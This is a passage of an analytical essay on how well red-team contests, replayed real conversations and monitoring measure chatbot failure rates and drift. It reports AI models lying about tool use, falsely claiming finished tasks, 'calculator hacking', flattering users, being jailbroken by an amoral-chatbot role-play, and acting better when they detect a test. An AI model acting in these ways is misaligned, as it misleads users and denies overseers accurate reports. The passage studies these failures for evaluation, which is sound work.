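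Kaur compared two widely used collections of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries to see how different the two mixes are. On one measure of similarity in wording, the attack prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. A measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the attack prompts may still be quite close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

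The messages in a test are also not independent. A contestant whose first trick fails will adjust it and try again, so each message depends on the ones before it. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start by another person, or at least with another random seed. If the 2,244 participants at DEF CON were evenly divided among the eight models, each model faced about 280 people. Counting people instead of replies, a run with no failures would give an upper bound of 3/280, or about 1 percent. That rate would apply to sessions of determined attack, so it makes no sense to multiply it by billions of ordinary messages.

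Even in a careful report, it's easy to confuse the share of prompts that produce a harmful response with the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur's example is the document that Anthropic published about its Claude 2 model in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found that four prompts, or 1.2 percent, produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive responses, but the published figures give only a range for the rate per response. That rate is 0.24 percent if only one of the five responses to each of the four prompts was that harmful, and 1.2 percent if all five were.

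### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound doesn't measure how much testers have learned from a result, so Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. In the main example, a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1 percent of prompts or, if the developer has halved the rate, 0.05 percent. Testers run 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, and see no harmful answers.

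If the rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean run is 0.999^520, or 59 percent. If it is 0.05 percent, the chance is 0.9995^520, or 77 percent. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the higher one should seem about 44 percent likely after it.

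For rare failures, the logarithm of the ratio is roughly −n times the difference between the two rates, here −520 × 0.0005 = −0.26. So if a failure is ten times rarer, testers need about ten times as many prompts to learn the same amount. The table gives some of Kaur's results. In the last column, the alternative hypothesis is always that the rate is half the one listed.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
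|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test collections Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Even that count overstates the amount of independent evidence, because authors often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If each template has 25 prompts and their outcomes have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

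The first row of the table shows that an afternoon of testing can provide substantial evidence. If a model fails either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds about 14-fold toward the lower rate. At such rates, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. Even one failure in 520 would favor the lower rate, since about five would be expected at the higher rate. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. A developer that says it has mostly stopped its chatbot from inventing landmarks can check this with a few hundred new questions, provided that they resemble the questions people ask.

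A failure that testers can reproduce also settles whether the model can fail in that way at all, which no number of clean runs can do. For this question, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm. If the procedure had a 1 in 100 chance of producing such a finding from a model incapable of the failure, the ratio is 100. A clean run leaves the ratio close to 1 because a model that fails very rarely looks almost the same as one that never does. Kaur warns against comparing this 100 with the 0.77, because the two numbers apply to different questions. As evidence about the *rate* of failure, one failure in 520 prompts has a ratio of only 1.54 in the worked case, enough to move an undecided person from 50 to 61 percent.

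Skilled attackers can learn much more from a failed attempt than the table suggests. Suppose a campaign by a good team would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the principle, and nobody has measured them for a real team. If the team would break both models equally often, its failure gives no evidence about which kind of model it tested.

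A successful attack in a public contest may reveal little about how good a model is. Attackers in the Gray Swan contest broke all 22 models, so how often attacks succeeded was more useful for comparing the models than whether any attack did. To work out how much a failed campaign reveals, organizers would have to give the same attackers a model known to have the flaw and measure how often they find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result.

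### Replaying real conversations through a new model

If contest messages are a poor guide to everyday use because they differ from ordinary messages, developers could test on ordinary ones. OpenAI has done this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which it described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 16, 2026).

OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data, and automatically removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discards the old model's reply, and has the unreleased model generate a new one. Another model checks whether each new reply fits any of a list of categories of misbehavior. The share of replies that fit a category is the forecast for that category. After release, OpenAI runs the same grading model on a sample of the new model's real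 replies and can compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which cover content such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

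The study's comparison set, Challenging Prompts, consists of prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on this set for decisions about releases. It is the closest thing in the study to red teaming, because someone picked the prompts for being difficult. But it has no live attackers who change tactics and no outsiders with ideas of their own, so the comparison can't show how a public exercise would have done.

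The two methods can be compared on nine content categories across three changes of model, which makes 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. The Challenging Prompts produced no extremist replies with any model, so they could not predict any change. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with one release, fell to 0.8 with the next and rose to 4.6 with the one after. This shows how an adversarial test that finds no problems can miss what is happening among users. But this one category also supplied three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses. Without it, the simulation would be right 9 times out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. In the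 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

The simulation also forecasts rates, which a contest can't do. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a behavior with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. In one especially good forecast, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools 198 times per 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the real figure was 207.

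Other forecasts were bad, and the worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had looked something up. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the live product, such as how tools behave, and much less to changes in what users ask. They estimate that with a perfect simulated setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulated setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

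Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. For calculator hacking, the no-change forecast was 11 per 100,000, which was wrong by a factor of three, while the simulation was wrong by a factor of 21. The no-change forecast was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

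The comparison with the Challenging Prompts is also less secure than it looks. The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, after the model's release but a day before they looked at any outcomes. They later corrected errors in the baselines, which reduced the simulation's advantage. They advise against treating the final result on rates as confirmation of their hypothesis. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own products, graded by its own model, although it published the failures in detail.

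Both the simulation and the lazy forecast depend on records of real use. To replay old conversations, a company must have kept them, and to assume that nothing will change, it must have measured the last model's rates after release. A company that had only held public exercises could do neither. In this study, monitoring made the testing before release informative. Even so, the rates for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompt during those weeks.

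The method is harder to apply to agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, websites and other programs, and letting an unreleased model use the real ones would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with coding agents. A judge model then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only copies of online services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

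### A version that outsiders can run

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

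The WildChat conversations were useful for forecasting even though they were two to three years old and many were trivial. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were just a greeting. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64 percent of the time. They also used it to find calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a behavior no contest organizer in 2024 would have thought to test for, at about the rate seen in real use.

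Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times larger in categories connected with tools and long tasks than in the rest, which is to be expected with a collection that consists mostly of short chats. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hiding this reasoning from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, but considerably worse for one category, in which the model presents a guess as a certainty.

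Unlike a contest, replaying WildChat gives an independent group a rough rate for ordinary chat and lets it compare companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies this way, though they acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favored other OpenAI models. But WildChat can't replace private records either, because measuring the error in its forecasts requires comparing them with rates from real use, and in this case only OpenAI could do that.

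### Can the model tell that it's a test?

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and behaves better than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness by showing GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test.

The copy labeled 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of replayed traffic as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional tests. Conventional tests were usually identifiable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model for fun or asking for help with schoolwork.

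A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. So the researchers searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. It made such remarks in 26.8 percent of cases in a set of tests for scheming, such as sabotaging work or hiding its abilities, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic and 0.007 percent in replayed traffic. An automated monitor also judged that these thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in the tests than in replayed conversations.

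The study did not include a public exercise, so it doesn't show how often models recognize one. A contestant who has 50 minutes to extract a credit card number probably doesn't sound much like a customer. If the model detects the difference and becomes more careful, the contest will understate how often it fails in everyday use. Any failures that contestants find are still real, and perhaps more notable if they happened despite the extra care. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens a clean result, one with no failures, more than it weakens a list of failures, and a company that wants to stop monitoring would be relying on the clean result.

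### Failures too rare to sample

Replayed conversations can also miss rare behavior. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 3 billion messages a day, something just below that limit would happen almost 15,000 times daily. That may be tolerable for impolite answers but clearly not for detailed help with a biological weapon.

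Larger samples help only up to a point. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of including. They suggest that later versions could replay more of the riskier conversations and then adjust the rates to account for this. That would still not help if the danger came from something the new model can do and the old one couldn't, because few users would have asked the old model for it.

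Red teamers can directly test strange requests that one user in several million might make, and can try them on abilities that no customer has used yet. OpenAI keeps red teaming for this reason. It describes Deployment Simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, which it still considers necessary for very rare, very severe failures.

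## How soon does a test result go out of date?

Even a carefully measured failure rate describes only one version of a model, and developers replace versions often. The best-known early evidence of how much this matters comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, the same questions.

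### Three months in 2023

| Task | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones, correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (an arithmetic puzzle), correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak, answered | 78% to 31% | 100% to 96% |
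| Opinion survey questions, answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Programs that run as delivered | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions that require combining several sources, correct | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, solved | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

The jailbreak results are the closest to red teaming. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly and placed each inside a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78 of them in March and 31 in June. A public exercise in March would have made GPT-4 look much easier to jailbreak than it was in June. GPT-3.5 barely improved against the same jailbreak, so its March result would still have been a good guide in June.

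Several of the other large changes were in format. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70 percent of the programs were correct, up from 52 percent in March. Format also contributed to the jump from 1.2 to 37.8 percent, because the March version sometimes gave the right answer in a form that the surrounding software could not read. These would still be failures for a business whose software depends on the format.

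The drop on prime numbers got the most attention. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this drop reflected a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", with neither really checking for divisors.

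Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The June score of 51.1 percent is about what a model would get by answering "composite" every time. If the March version still recognized 97.6 percent of the primes, its score of 84.0 percent means it got about 70 percent of the composites right. Checking the last digit would achieve roughly that, because the added numbers were a random sample of composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out numbers with such small factors. The revision therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had been good at telling primes from composites and got worse.

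A change in behavior is enough to make an old red-team result out of date, though, because it makes no difference to a user whether a chatbot has lost the ability to refuse a dangerous request or has merely stopped refusing.

GPT-4's score on the medical exam was much more stable, falling by only about four points. But 12.2 percent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. An average score can therefore stay nearly the same while individual results go out of date.

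### The app and the programming interface

Most people use ChatGPT through an app or a website, but researchers usually test it through the API, which lets software send messages to the model directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the two give the same results, and then whether the API gave the same results two months apart.

They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed the first signs of mania. The same 14 opening messages went to GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API. Two research assistants scored each reply for four bad behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four good ones, such as suggesting professional help. They scored stronger instances higher and could count a behavior more than once in a reply.

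GPT-4o scored far worse through the API than in the app. Its average score for bad behavior was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the app, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 did better through the API, where its score for good behavior was 5.1, compared with 3.2 in the app, although with 14 conversations in each group this gap could be chance. No fixed correction would turn an API result into a prediction about the app. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that system prompts, filters and other layers could account for such differences, but they could not see which applied.

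GPT-5's bad behavior scored roughly ten times as high as its good behavior in tests from mid-August 2025, shortly after its release. In early October, in tests through the same API endpoint (the model name to which a program sends its requests), good behavior scored higher than bad by a similar factor.

The August figures came from an earlier run of SpiralBench, a benchmark created by coauthor Sam Paech. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the 14 openings that both runs shared. But SpiralBench originally tracked nine behaviors, and the new study tracked eight. The instructions to the simulated user, the software or the settings might also have differed. Chance could have played some part too, because there were so few conversations.

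The most likely explanation is that OpenAI updated GPT-5 and the endpoint switched to the new version. A change in the simulated user or the software would probably have shifted GPT-4o's API scores too, but those were about the same in August and October. OpenAI's documentation also says the endpoint uses whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently runs, so one would expect the model to change. Rerunning the August version would have settled the question, but the endpoint gives access only to the current one.

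Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can change the next day. The apparent change was an improvement, and the GPT-4o results held up over the same two months. But the reversal does show that nobody could have told from the endpoint's name which of the two results would last.

### Five days in April 2025

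OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, roughly one every ten weeks. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings tended to favor agreeable answers.

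Before release, OpenAI put the updated model through four kinds of checks. Automated tests measured its skills and behavior. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes topics such as suicide. Staff with experience in shaping model behavior talked to it at length. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's.

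The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. It went with the favorable results over the testers' unease, a decision that Willison (2025), a software developer, called the biggest miss.

OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively. Over the next two days it watched early usage and internal signals, including feedback from users. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according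 to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and much shorter explanation.

No public exercise held before the update was ready could have caught this, because the sycophantic version did not yet exist. An exercise on the finished update might have helped, but probably only if the organizers had asked contestants to look for flattery. The strongest evidence for an exercise is that the expert testers noticed something after spending time with the model. OpenAI concluded that it should give such testing more weight, and it planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback before a release.

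The case is also awkward for supporters of monitoring, because OpenAI had data from real users before the full release and read them as approval. If people prefer flattery, a company that counts thumbs-up ratings will see a more sycophantic model as a better one. Replaying old conversations through the new version would have helped only if somebody had graded the replies for sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say exactly which signals changed its mind over the weekend, so it's hard to know whether it was responding to its routine monitoring or to users' complaints. People used the faulty version for several days before the company withdrew it, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm.

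### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can also change a product's behavior without training the model. On May 14, 2025, X users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these questions was about a baseball player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning.

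The behavior stopped within a few hours, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that whoever changed the prompt had circumvented its review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). This time it began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change (IT-Online).

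Grok's case was easy to detect because Grok answers people in public on X. If a private assistant had brought up the same subject with a few thousand users, each would have seen only their own conversation.

Faults in the serving software are harder to spot. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's explanation. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted the text as the model produced it. The third was in a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and the bugs' symptoms varied between them, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

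At the worst hour, on August 31, the routing bug affected 16 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. Most people testing the model then would have seen good answers most of the time. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, dates one of the bugs from August 5 to September 4 and credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline in quality, and privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting what engineers could see. Stricter privacy is good for users in most other ways, so this delay is a tradeoff in monitoring and not just a mistake to correct.

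Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Three changes overlapped, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before answering, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
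- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. It removed the line on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

The March 26 bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the prompt change. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It later thanked the users who had posted specific, reproducible examples, which it said allowed it to find and fix the faults.

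Anthropic did explain the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that when complaints grew, executives pointed to that setting and to another announced feature, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Nine days later the company published its account of all three changes, which Fortune described as going further than the first explanation. The announced change had probably made the hidden bug harder to recognize, because it could explain why the tool seemed less intelligent.

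Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as its customers. Two unrelated changes had made the March 26 bug harder to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external versions.

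### How to tell drift from noise

Users may notice that a model has changed, but to measure the change, a tester has to ask the same questions before and after and allow for the model's ordinary randomness. Chen and colleagues estimated that randomness by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between March and June, 27 percent of the answers changed, far more than randomness alone would produce.

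In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) develops this idea into a general procedure and compares it to checking a laboratory scale before trusting it. The study, published in October, uses two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 questions tests whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or influence than its task requires. Each question comes in six wordings, for 180 prompts in total. Another AI model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

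The procedure begins with a null test, in which the same model answers all the questions twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test for 40 combinations of model and settings. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level.

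The next step is to work out the smallest shift that the test can reliably detect. Suppose the measured difference has a standard error of s, meaning that chance typically pushes it off by about that much. A conventional test calls a difference real if it is more than 1.96s from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96s, the measurement would fall short of that line half the time. To exceed it 80 percent of the time, the true shift has to be larger by another 0.84s:

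minimum detectable drift = 1.96s + 0.84s = 2.8s

Because s shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. Adding new wordings of the same question helps less, since a model that answers one wording badly will probably answer the others badly too.

With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 points when the model initially gave aligned answers nearly every time, and about 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points, so a model's refusal rate might fall from 87 to 77 percent without the test reliably showing it. Telling a failure rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent would take about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model.

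Given these numbers, a company that reruns a few dozen prompts after an update and sees no difference has ruled out only a very large shift. Kaplan recommends reporting, with every such result, how large a change the test could have missed. A better AI judge would hardly reduce the noise, because most of it came from the models' own randomness and only 2 to 16 percent from the judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after the update, they mostly cancel out, unless the change lies entirely in something it cannot recognize.

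A public exercise is a poor baseline for measuring later change. Contestants improvise, and the next group will attack in different ways, so a change in the success rate could come from either the contestants or the model. Organizers can avoid this problem by saving the prompts and rerunning them, but then they are doing repeated testing rather than a one-off exercise.

### Drift that reasoning hides

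Kaplan checked that the procedure detects drift by deliberately causing some. Kaplan trained the models further on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave worse on unrelated subjects. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on correct answers, so that any difference would come from the harmful content and not from the extra training.

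Qwen can reason before it answers, and a setting turns this off. The figures below are the percentage-point drops in the share of aligned answers to the resources-and-influence questions.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

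The model trained on 75 percent harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on good advice when reasoning was on, but its share of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning off. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2 percent of the time with reasoning and 42 percent without. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a couple of hundred words) were enough to hide about four-fifths of the drift.

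Kaplan found little sign that the model was disguising bad intentions. Its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and harmful reasoning was rarely followed by a harmless answer. Reasoning seemed to hide some of the drift, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly, or possibly because reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text also seemed to hide some of the drift, which fits the first explanation better, although that result is less certain.

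People who deploy models often shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money. A safety test run with reasoning on may not apply to those products, even if they use the same weights. Anthropic's March 4 change was to this kind of setting, so a test run with the old default would have covered a different configuration from the one most customers had afterward. Nothing suggests that the change made Claude Code less safe, and Kaplan's experiments don't involve Claude.

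An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score barely moved after the harmful training, but the score for resources and influence fell by about 18 points. Harmless extra training on correct medical advice also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning off. Kaplan calls these observations exploratory, but they matter for any business that trains a model on its own data and assumes that the developer's safety tests still apply.

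The study is limited because both models are small, most training runs were done only once, and Kaplan did not test any real provider updates. Larger models might hide more or less drift. The AI judges also rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. How test-like a question looked did not predict how much the answers drifted, but a model that deliberately behaved better when tested could still defeat this method.

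### What pinned versions and regression tests solve

The simplest way to keep a test result current is to keep the model the same. A business that uses a pinned version can test it thoroughly, deploy it and decide when to move to a newer one. Pinning also allows before-and-after comparisons, since both versions remain available for a time. Chen and colleagues could run their study only because OpenAI still offered the March version in June.

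The provider decides how long a version stays available. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and then required developers to update. Pinning a version also prevents only some of the changes described above.

| Case | What changed | Would pinning the weights have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The weights | Yes, for anyone able to stay on the earlier version |
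| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | No |
| GPT-5 endpoint, August to October 2025 | Probably the model behind the name | Probably |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | The serving software | No |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | The reasoning setting, session software and system prompt | No, although programs using the API directly were unaffected |

Regression tests can catch some of what pinning misses. These are fixed sets of checks that a business reruns whenever something may have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a version for companies that build on someone else's model. The company first writes down measurable requirements for the model. For a coding assistant, these might be that 95 percent of its database programs pass their tests, all of its structured data has the right format, and none of its code fails a security check. The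 company tests each requirement separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. If an update misses any threshold, staff review it before the company adopts it.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. In one case, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but identical prompts could also pass in one run and fail in another, so the difference may have been chance. A handful of runs can't distinguish between these explanations without something like Kaplan's null test.

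Nobody has a good way to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what a product does. Stricter thresholds catch more failures but cause more false alarms, and frequent testing costs money. When a test does fail, an outsider usually can't tell whether the provider changed the weights, the safety rules or the servers. A business that cannot pin the model to one version has to accept the update. It can rewrite its prompts, switch to another model or turn off the feature, but by then its customers may already have been using the new version.

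Regression tests also catch only failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had many tests in April 2025 but none for sycophancy. It has since added one, which should help if the same fault returns.

Even if the model, prompt and software all stay the same, people may start using the product for something new. In explaining the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A test from the spring of 2024 might have treated flattery as a minor annoyance, which it is for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it is much more dangerous for a user who is deciding whether to stop taking medication. Neither pinning the model nor rerunning the old tests would have addressed this new risk, because it came from a change in what people were asking.

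## What does watching real use reveal, and what does it miss?

A provider has records of people's conversations with its chatbot, so it can notice when they start asking for different things. The organizers of a public exercise have only the contestants' conversations from the event.

### How a provider monitors use

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which flag messages or whole conversations in categories such as sexual content or help with weapons. The provider can then block the reply or pass the case to its staff. Classifiers find only content that fits a category somebody has defined.

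Anthropic built Clio, its tool for grouping similar conversations, to find patterns that nobody had defined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups.
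3. The system throws out any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups into broader and narrower topics, which analysts can browse on a map.

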